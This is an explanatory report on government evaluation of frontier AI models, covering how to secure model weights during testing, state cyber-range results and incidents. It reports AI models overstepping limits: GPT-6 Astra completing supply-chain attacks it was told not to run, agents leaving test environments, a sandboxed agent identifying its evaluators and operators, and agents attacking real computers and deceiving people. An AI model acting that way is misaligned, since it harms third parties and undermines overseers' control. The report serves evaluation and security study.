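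Remote testing has its own risks. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes several, from an evaluator who carelessly leaves login details unsecured to a foreign government that breaks into the evaluator's systems. If the evaluator has only API access, the intruder can query the model but won't find the weights. Such access is still serious when the model is a helpful-only version.

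Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on site because this allows much tighter control over access, but they consider it generally unfeasible for now. No global body inspects AI companies the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. This is a bigger problem for the EU's AI Office than for CAISI, since most frontier developers are American.

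A secure room suits white-box tests because officials can study the weights without taking them away, but the developer owns the machines and could record the test questions. If the questions are classified, the government would have to accredit the room. American defence contractors already run accredited rooms, so a developer could build one too, but the room would need enough computing power to run the model.

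In a commercial cloud, officials rent the machines and hold the passwords, but the cloud company runs the building and the hardware. Google sells cloud computing and also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might not want their weights on its machines. Secure enclaves can hide data from the cloud company, though the Gemini trial revealed gaps in this protection. Amazon and Microsoft run separate data centres for classified American government work, so a classified evaluation could run in a commercial cloud.

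An isolated facility protects the test questions best. It would also contain an agent that tried to leave the test environment, as several did in 2026. Officials could take a fingerprint of the weights on arrival and use it to confirm, when they rerun a test a year later, that the model is identical.

The drawbacks are mostly practical. An isolated facility can't give a model the open internet access that AISI allowed in one cyber exercise. Developers also run their models on private software, so officials would need a copy and perhaps help from the engineers who wrote it. Hosting a model would therefore expose this software as well as the model's weights.

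### How long it takes to copy a model

Mistral Large 4 makes a convenient example because its size is public. Mistral (2026) gives it as 1.05 trillion parameters, which are essentially the weights. If each takes up one byte, the model occupies

1.05 × 10¹² × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes

An accelerator (a processor for AI work) such as NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights therefore takes at least 1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1 accelerators, or 14 in practice. Since a byte is eight bits, a thief has to move 8.4 × 10¹² bits:

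- at 1 gigabit a second, 8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,400 seconds, or 2 hours 20 minutes
- at 100 kilobits a second, 8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 84 million seconds, or about 2.7 years

A thief could copy a model's weights overnight over a fast connection, but would have to go unnoticed for years over a slow one. A facility that holds valuable weights should therefore cap its outgoing traffic, preferably with hardware that an intruder can't reconfigure. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

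The cap does little harm to ordinary testing. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a limit of 100 kilobits per second allows about 3,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the 100 million tokens that the institutes allowed Kimi K3 in one attempt would take about nine hours to send out. Evaluators who keep the simulated network inside the facility need to send out only the score.

Evaluators doing white-box testing have to study a model's internal states inside, because there is too much data to transmit quickly. If a model has 60 layers and produces 8,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token, its internal states come to 960,000 bytes per token, which would take 77 seconds to transmit.

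The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. The compressed sizes below come from Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*.

| Version | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 100 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1,050 GB | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.7 years |
| Mistral's four-bit version | About 610 GB | 1 hour 21 minutes | 1.5 years |
| Smallest unofficial version | 233 GB | 31 minutes | 7 months |

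Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the smallest version loses, but a spy might accept a slightly worse model that arrives two years sooner.

The 14 accelerators in the example are not quite enough, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so 16 is a more realistic number. Newer accelerators hold more, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that all of Mistral's own examples use eight. The model activates only 52 billion parameters at each step, but this saves computation rather than memory because the next step may need different ones. Mistral has published these weights, so the example illustrates only size. Developers of closed models rarely disclose how large theirs are.

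The most important omission is physical theft. A person can carry a terabyte out on a drive the size of a matchbox, so the large size of the weights protects them only if guards also control what people carry in and out.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of a company's research ideas are small enough to leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Officials who work inside a developer's secure room may learn more of these ideas than officials who run a finished model in a government building.

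### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, sets out the most widely used scale for the security of weights. The scale has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), and each includes the protections of the level below.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, access logs |
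| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, no personal devices nearby |
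| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain defences strong enough for these attackers |

SL4 and SL5 can involve the same attacker, but they differ in how badly it wants the weights. RAND's fourth category covers operations that a leading agency can carry out more than 100 times a year, while the fifth covers the few to which it devotes its best people and tools. Stealing a model that could break into military networks might well be one of those few, so a state evaluator that holds such a model should aim for SL5.

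RAND based its security levels on 38 ways of stealing weights, including bribery, infected software and an armed break-in, and on interviews with 32 experts. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed much more about what leading states can do. Several national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of never become public. The upper levels therefore depend heavily on judgement, and RAND warns that its lists of security measures are not a complete standard.

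Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since tried to write a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker with state-level infrastructure and knowledge years ahead of anything public. They belong to a task force that has more than 50 participants from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data centres and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

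RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built data centre. Engineers would divide the system into compartments so that a break-in at one doesn't give access to the others. They would connect some compartments with data diodes, which physically let data travel in only one direction. They would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that a program or circuit does what its designers specified. RAND maintains that governments could build such centres today with proven technology.

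This design suits evaluation better than it suits a commercial service. In 2024 RAND assumed that a frontier model has to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate it. An evaluation copy has no customers, so nobody would lose money if the system were down for a day. A few dozen testers could send questions in through one diode and receive answers through another, slower one.

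A spy with the right equipment can sometimes reconstruct data from the faint electrical and radio signals that computers give off. Governments also have experience with this threat, which most companies ignore. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, data centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against it. A classified building therefore has an advantage in defending against a leading intelligence service.

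Developers cannot easily check whether a particular government facility is secure enough. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard made specifically for AI data centres. The American standards body, NIST, has begun work on the problem with a draft analysis of threats and gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), with comments due by 25 September. A July workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) lists a separate framework from CAISI, a RAND standard for SL3 and the task force's work on SL5. Until one of these becomes an accepted standard, a developer asked to hand over its weights must rely largely on the evaluator's own assurances about how well it will protect them.

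### What the evaluators have to work with

UK AISI is the best-funded civilian evaluator and has more than 100 technical staff. If ministers spread its £360 million over five years, it would get £72 million a year, several times CAISI's budget. When the government founded the institute, it promised priority access to Britain's national AI computers, which now include Isambard-AI in Bristol, with more than 5,000 accelerators. A model like Mistral Large 4 could run on 16 of them, about 0.3% of the total. But Isambard-AI is a university machine shared by researchers across the country, which makes it a questionable place to keep a model that foreign spies want.

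CAISI could also afford the hardware. At an assumed $30,000 each, 16 accelerators would cost $480,000, or about 5% of its reported $10 million a year. Guarding them would be harder. Staffing one security post around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works perhaps 35. CAISI would also need engineers to run the machines, and room for more than one developer's model. Borrowing a secure facility makes more sense for the centre than building one.

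CAISI has partners that could lend it a secure computing site. Evaluators from other agencies can join its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. When the government set up the taskforce in 2024, its members included the NSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have both supercomputers and classified buildings. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The number of these evaluations that took place in classified settings is not public.

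The NSA has the secure buildings and cleared staff, but its budget is secret. The best public figure, $10.8 billion for 2013, comes from documents that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The share of the NSA's money and computing that goes to testing AI is unknown. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the classified benchmark will get. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order also directs the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI. This work could include joint testing.

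A few classified projects have become public. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a top-secret environment. In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that an OpenAI reasoning model would run on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory that was due to move to a classified network. The model was for scientific research rather than evaluation, but the agreement shows that a leading developer will put a closed model on a government machine if it trusts the host and sees a benefit.

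### How well governments have kept their own secrets

The best-known failure happened at the Office of Personnel Management, the American government's human resources agency. In 2015 it discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records on about 22 million people. The records included 5.6 million people's fingerprints and security clearance applications, which list applicants' debts, relatives and foreign contacts. The hackers had used a contractor's login, and a congressional investigation found that the agency had neglected years of warnings from its inspector general. The theft matters for AI evaluation because a foreign intelligence service could use the applications to choose which cleared officials to blackmail or bribe.

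That agency had ordinary civilian security, so a supporter of state testing could answer that nobody proposes to keep weights there. The NSA's loss of its own hacking tools is harder to dismiss. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. Other hackers built one of the tools into WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers worldwide in May 2017, including some in British hospitals. How the Shadow Brokers obtained the tools has never become public.

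Spies and careless insiders have removed not only small files, such as hacking tools, but also data on the scale of a frontier model. In 2016 investigators searched the home of Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking material home for about 20 years, and seized about 50 terabytes. Not all of it was classified, but that much storage could hold 47 copies of Mistral Large 4. That year a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, also stole the agency's hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA's internal reviewers put the loss at up to 34 terabytes. They found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency had no effective control over removable drives. They also admitted that the CIA might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks hadn't published the tools.

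RAND cites the NSA and CIA leaks as severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security. It also mentions Iran's nuclear programme, where attackers got malicious software into a plant that had no internet connection. Isolation makes theft slower and riskier, but people still have to bring in updates and take out results.

Relying on a cloud company for security doesn't necessarily help. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and read the email of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which now houses CAISI. A federal review board blamed Microsoft's security practices and concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion.

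These cases are a strong argument against trusting a facility only because it is classified. They can't show how often governments fail, since nobody outside knows how many secrets governments have kept or how many thefts they have missed. Several of the cases are about ten years old, and the agencies have had time to improve. But three of the main weaknesses were shared passwords, uncontrolled drives and too much trust in contractors, and a new evaluation facility could have the same problems unless somebody checks for them regularly.

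### How developers compare

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases the company had given the weights to outsiders, as a developer would have to do for a government-hosted evaluation.

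Developers' own defences have also failed. Besides Linwei Ding's theft from Google, in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology. OpenAI did not tell the public about the break-in, which became known when *The New York Times* reported it in 2024.

When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it did not aim to stop attacks by the most sophisticated insiders or by states that specifically target the company. Its goal fell short of RAND's SL4. A classified facility that followed its own rules would probably have kept the weights safer than Anthropic's servers did at the time.

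In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) doubt that voluntary commitments will be enough, because companies are competing and their practices vary. After studying seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, they judge that standards enforced by law would protect model weights best but would also burden companies most. Their ratings are estimates, because no such regime for AI existed to measure.

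### The cost of a second copy

Copying a model to a government facility for testing can increase the risk of theft, even if the facility is more secure than the developer's. The developer still needs its own copy to serve customers, so the government's copy is an extra one that thieves could target. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one of the ways thieves obtain weights, but a more secure copy also adds some risk.

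Suppose, as a made-up example, that five developers each have a 2% chance per year of having their model's weights stolen. The expected number of models stolen is then 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 a year. If the government also keeps copies of all five in a facility with half that risk, a 1% chance per year of a break-in that exposes every model, this adds 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year and raises the expected number of models stolen by half.

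The real increase could be larger, because a building with five frontier models is worth more effort to attackers than any single company. The Congressional Research Service's warning about collecting model details in federal systems also applies here. If this extra effort tripled the annual chance of a break-in to 3%, the facility would add an expected loss of 0.15 models a year, more than all five developers combined would lose on their own.

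If evaluators deleted their copies and held each model for only one month a year, the original 0.05 would fall to about 0.004, assuming that theft is equally likely at any time. To rerun old tests on the identical model, they would have to ask the developer for the same weights again, which they could check against a saved fingerprint. They could also stagger the evaluations so that the facility never held more than one company's model.

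A state can also use its security expertise without taking the weights. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government staff vetting and to government penetration testers, who try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Both services would help protect the developer's own copy of the weights, which exists all year round, and would give officials a safer room in which to test the model.

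## What state evaluations have found

The strongest published evidence from state evaluators concerns hacking. In April 2026, the best model that UK AISI had tested completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in three of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a better-protected network in every run they finished. OpenAI credits state evaluators with finding flaws in its products, but there is no public record of a state evaluation delaying a release.

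### The Last Ones

The weakly defended network is The Last Ones, which UK AISI and CAISI also used to test Kimi K3. The agent starts with a way into the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones. The agent has a standard set of hacking tools and works in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result. When it runs out of working memory, software condenses what it has done so far. The 20 hours a human expert would need for the whole route is AISI's estimate, not a timed result.

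AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten and that GPT-5.5 finished three times. AISI had earlier counted two successes for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

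Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed result reasonably well. For x successes in n attempts, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, the formula gives (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The table shows the same calculation for the other results, including those that UK AISI and CAISI published in July.

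| Model | Reported | Attempts finished | Average steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not given | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not given | 31–83% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 | 2–40% |
| Best closed model (unnamed) | July | 7 of 10 | Not given | 40–89% |

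The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. Randomly shuffling their nine successes among the 20 attempts would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time, so the scores alone are weak evidence that the newer version is better. An evaluator would need about 40 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. In a later AISI test, the median successful run cost $168 or $429, depending on the model. At those prices, 40 attempts would cost roughly $7,000 to $17,000, which a state institute can afford.

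One success in ten attempts is enough to show that the model can carry out the whole attack under those conditions, but ten failures don't prove that it can't. An attacker doesn't need a reliable model. With a 30% success rate against each of five similar targets, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

The intervals reflect only chance variation between attempts on this one network, so they don't show how often a model would succeed against a different company. AISI's range had a deliberate route through it and no defenders, and more attempts wouldn't change either condition.

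The newer Mythos Preview also did better on Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It completed the range in three of ten attempts, whereas the April version had never finished it. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The improvement shows how quickly pre-deployment evaluation results can go out of date.

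The scores also depend on how much computation the evaluators use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two ranges. Each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount of progress. Performance was still rising at the largest budgets, so a result at 100 million tokens is a minimum.

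AISI measures the speed of progress with a separate set of 95 shorter hacking tasks. It estimates how long each would take an expert and finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth from about threefold to almost sixfold a year.

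Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but the margin is unclear because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### Zero Energy

AISI wrote in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy a test to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had got through it.

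Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, software on its machines that detects attacks automatically, and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI told the agent to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further instructions.

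In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate starts at 76%, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the old and new models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

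Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run real network. It had no security team to respond to alarms, and its machines lacked recent security updates. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the agents access to internal systems without their having to break through the outer defences first. This mistake affected every run, so the perfect scores don't show whether the models could have got in from outside. The mistake matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed the same test.

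On the other hand, AISI believes the models can probably do more than it has shown, and better software around the agent or human guidance could improve the results. Many real companies also have old, neglected equipment that Zero Energy lacked. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, but warned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

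OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards against dangerous help with hacking, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is consistent with AISI's account, which said that it tested the models with their safeguards off. How much an ordinary customer could get the model to do depends on how well the safeguards work, which Zero Energy didn't test.

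### Attacks that nobody asked for

The tests described so far measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. AISI has also tested whether models attack things they have been told to leave alone. In its July study of cheating on cyber tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried something out of scope or explicitly prohibited in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

In September, AISI reported on its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. The agent worked on a security exercise in a fully simulated environment, including a simulated internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of the exercise. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's programs depend on.

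| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The two higher percentages would fit 14 successes in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol. The Wilson intervals would then be about 18–43% and 2–17%, which don't overlap. More runs would make the intervals narrower, so the gap between the two models is probably real.

AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, so the percentages apply to the underlying model, and customers of the finished product should see much less of this behaviour. AISI's test setup may also account for part of it. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A clear refusal might have prevented some of those attacks.

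AISI partly addressed this by rewriting the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets outside that scope. This is more worrying than the 29.2% figure because unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for it.

The main limitation, in AISI's view, is that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. That could bias the result in either direction, since a model might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it concludes that no real person can be harmed. Tests are hard to hide from capable agents. In April AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline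 of some of the institute's research.

Other evidence suggests that Astra behaves better than its predecessor in some settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, covering 54,218 tasks, in which Astra's actions drew 34 serious warnings and Sol's drew 73. Both results can be right, because a model may break fewer rules overall but break them more seriously during a difficult security task. OpenAI cautioned in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

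### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's recent published evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones. The first major one, in 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. A later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI also reported that, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

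The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most detailed. CAISI (2026) was able to run the model itself on cloud processors because DeepSeek had published the weights. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it had configured the model correctly. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, all chosen before it saw the results. The table shows some of the benchmarks.

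| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Taken from a university's platform | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | A few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 63% | 46% |

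CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that were tested on different sets of tasks. It converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which is 460 points more than DeepSeek V4's 800, so its odds of solving a given task are about 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

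CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's published scores made it look only about two months behind, although the company acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its own paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. UK AISI tested only the model's hacking ability and found that it matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The estimates differ partly because they cover different skills, so none of them is the true lag.

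DeepSeek does much worse on the private questions, but this doesn't prove that developers train on the public ones, because the private tests may simply be harder. The public science test is almost too easy for all three models, which leaves little room for a gap between them, and DeepSeek also falls far behind on hacking challenges from a university's platform. The private tests are still a useful check on a developer's own choice of benchmarks.

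The V4 evaluation is more informative about competition between the United States and China than about danger. CAISI compared prices and found V4 cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. It published no test of whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. At least five had been published by then: the three evaluations of Chinese models described above, and two from late 2024 by its predecessor and the British institute, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If there were no others, at least 35 remained private. The published evaluations may not be representative. CAISI may have found serious problems in American models and reported them only to the developers, while publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models in full.

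### Biology, and tests that anyone can use

State evaluators have published much less about biological and chemical weapons than about hacking. AISI's clearest results come from two private sets of questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Human experts averaged 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. In 2024, AISI first tested a model that beat biology PhD holders, and by December 2025 the best models scored far higher than they did. The questions test knowledge, so a high score doesn't show that the model could guide a beginner through a real experiment.

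In October 2026, AISI also studied a safeguard for open-weight protein models, in which the developer removes dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and largely preserved the models' other abilities, but further training could undo it. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model because the developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

Governments have also helped create public tests. In March 2026 AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which it described as the first systematic test of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. CAISI built its hacking benchmark from 285 difficult challenges on an Arizona State University platform. Public tests let outsiders check the evaluators' work, but developers can also train their models on them. Evaluators can therefore measure progress with a private set and use a public one to show how their methods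 work. CAISI took a similar approach when it reproduced DeepSeek's science score before turning to PortBench.

### What changed as a result

The best-documented case of a state evaluation affecting a product is CAISI's July 2025 search for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two new flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

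CAISI's staff at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then found that an attack combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent succeeded about half the time. OpenAI cites "rapid feedback loops to resolve related vulnerabilities" as a benefit of the partnership.

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the system worked, but CAISI attacked the released version later. The case therefore supports testing after launch as well as before. OpenAI also says its work with UK AISI on biological misuse strengthened its safeguards. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which wants to show that its voluntary agreements work and would have had less reason to publicise a warning it ignored.

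Examples of a state evaluation delaying a release are harder to find. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra after its own assessment found preliminary signs that the model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI was still planning the government tests at the time. AISI tested Astra for out-of-scope attacks before the release, but OpenAI still released the model on 3 September. AISI published its results on 28 September. OpenAI may have adjusted its safeguards in response, but neither side has said so publicly. The American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June also followed a discovery by a researcher at Amazon, not a state evaluator.

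The effect on governments is easier to see. According to TRT Haber, AISI gave the Prime Minister its Zero Energy results before his 30 November call for clear limits to keep AI under human control. The NCSC told organisations that their risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and that security flaws should be dealt with within hours rather than days. It admitted that this advice was not new, only more urgent.

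State evaluations can also help customers and officials judge a developer's claims without having to rely on the developer alone. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and warned that it was dangerous, sceptics suspected that the company was exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence. AISI's tests confirmed that the model was a clear step up from its predecessors, but also showed that GPT-5.5 was about as good.

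### A state and a private evaluation of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, a private security company, also tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, which allows a comparison with AISI's evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges used real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The ratings are predictions, and they aren't a very reliable guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

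| | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Version from before release for the supply-chain test; safeguards off | Worked with OpenAI; safeguard settings not given |
| Time | Total not given; median Zero Energy run of 42.6 hours | Not given |
| Independence | Public body that needs the developer's cooperation | Private company that needs the developer's cooperation; funding of this test not given |
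| Publication | Unfavourable findings about behaviour, with detailed limitations | Scores and general descriptions of new flaws, with thanks to OpenAI |

Neither evaluator is clearly better. Irregular's test uses real products, and its 226 challenges can measure improvement more precisely than ten attempts on one network. It should also lead to repairs, because Irregular is reporting the new flaws to the people who can fix them. AISI can follow an agent through a whole network, and it published evidence that Astra attacks things it shouldn't. Irregular's article thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security, which makes Irregular sound more like a partner than an inspector, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

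The two evaluations use "hardened" differently, so their findings on well-protected targets seem to conflict. Irregular, which used the term for the most secure real products, found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI reported that Astra broke into a hardened network every time, but that network, though sensibly protected, lacked recent updates and one important Windows defence. OpenAI reported that in its own tests Astra had found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control. A reader of only one of these reports could easily overestimate or underestimate the model.

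Irregular also tested the models' ability to evade detection, which Zero Energy couldn't measure. Astra succeeded in only 52% of these tests, almost the same as Sol's 51%, even though Astra was much better at most other tasks. This suggests that a good security team would still have some chance of catching Astra.

### Whether it mattered that the evaluator was a state

No published result shows that classified knowledge improved a test. American nuclear-weapons officials have tested Claude, but if secret knowledge helped them find something, they have good reasons not to publish it. The public evidence therefore can't show whether classified knowledge gives governments an advantage in testing, as they claim.

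The published tests relied heavily on outside expertise. SpecterOps, an American security company, designed and built the ranges for AISI's research on multi-step attacks, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*, and helped with Zero Energy. AISI worked with Irregular on how much computation evaluators should allow. CAISI used commercial processors to test DeepSeek V4. A well-funded private evaluator could have bought most of this expertise and hardware.

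The NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made the clearest contribution from elsewhere in the state by reviewing the security design of Zero Energy. It knows a great deal about how real organisations defend themselves, so its review probably made the network more realistic, but nobody has published a comparison with a version designed without its help. The NCSC could also turn the results into official advice within a day, which a private evaluator couldn't have done.

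CAISI could find out how much classified knowledge adds to an evaluation without revealing any of it. It could test the same ten models on a classified and an unclassified set of questions, and publish only whether the two sets ranked the models differently. If the rankings were almost identical, governments would have less reason to keep such tests to themselves.

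## Incident reports: escaped agents and political pressure

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test attacked real computers and tried to deceive real people. OpenAI ran one of these tests, the security company Irregular built several, and UK AISI ran another. In each case the testers had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards and weren't watching closely enough to stop an agent in time. UK AISI noticed its incident soonest, but there are too few cases to show that states contain agents better than companies do. State and private evaluators also face outside pressure. CAISI lost two directors between April and July, and private testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they test.

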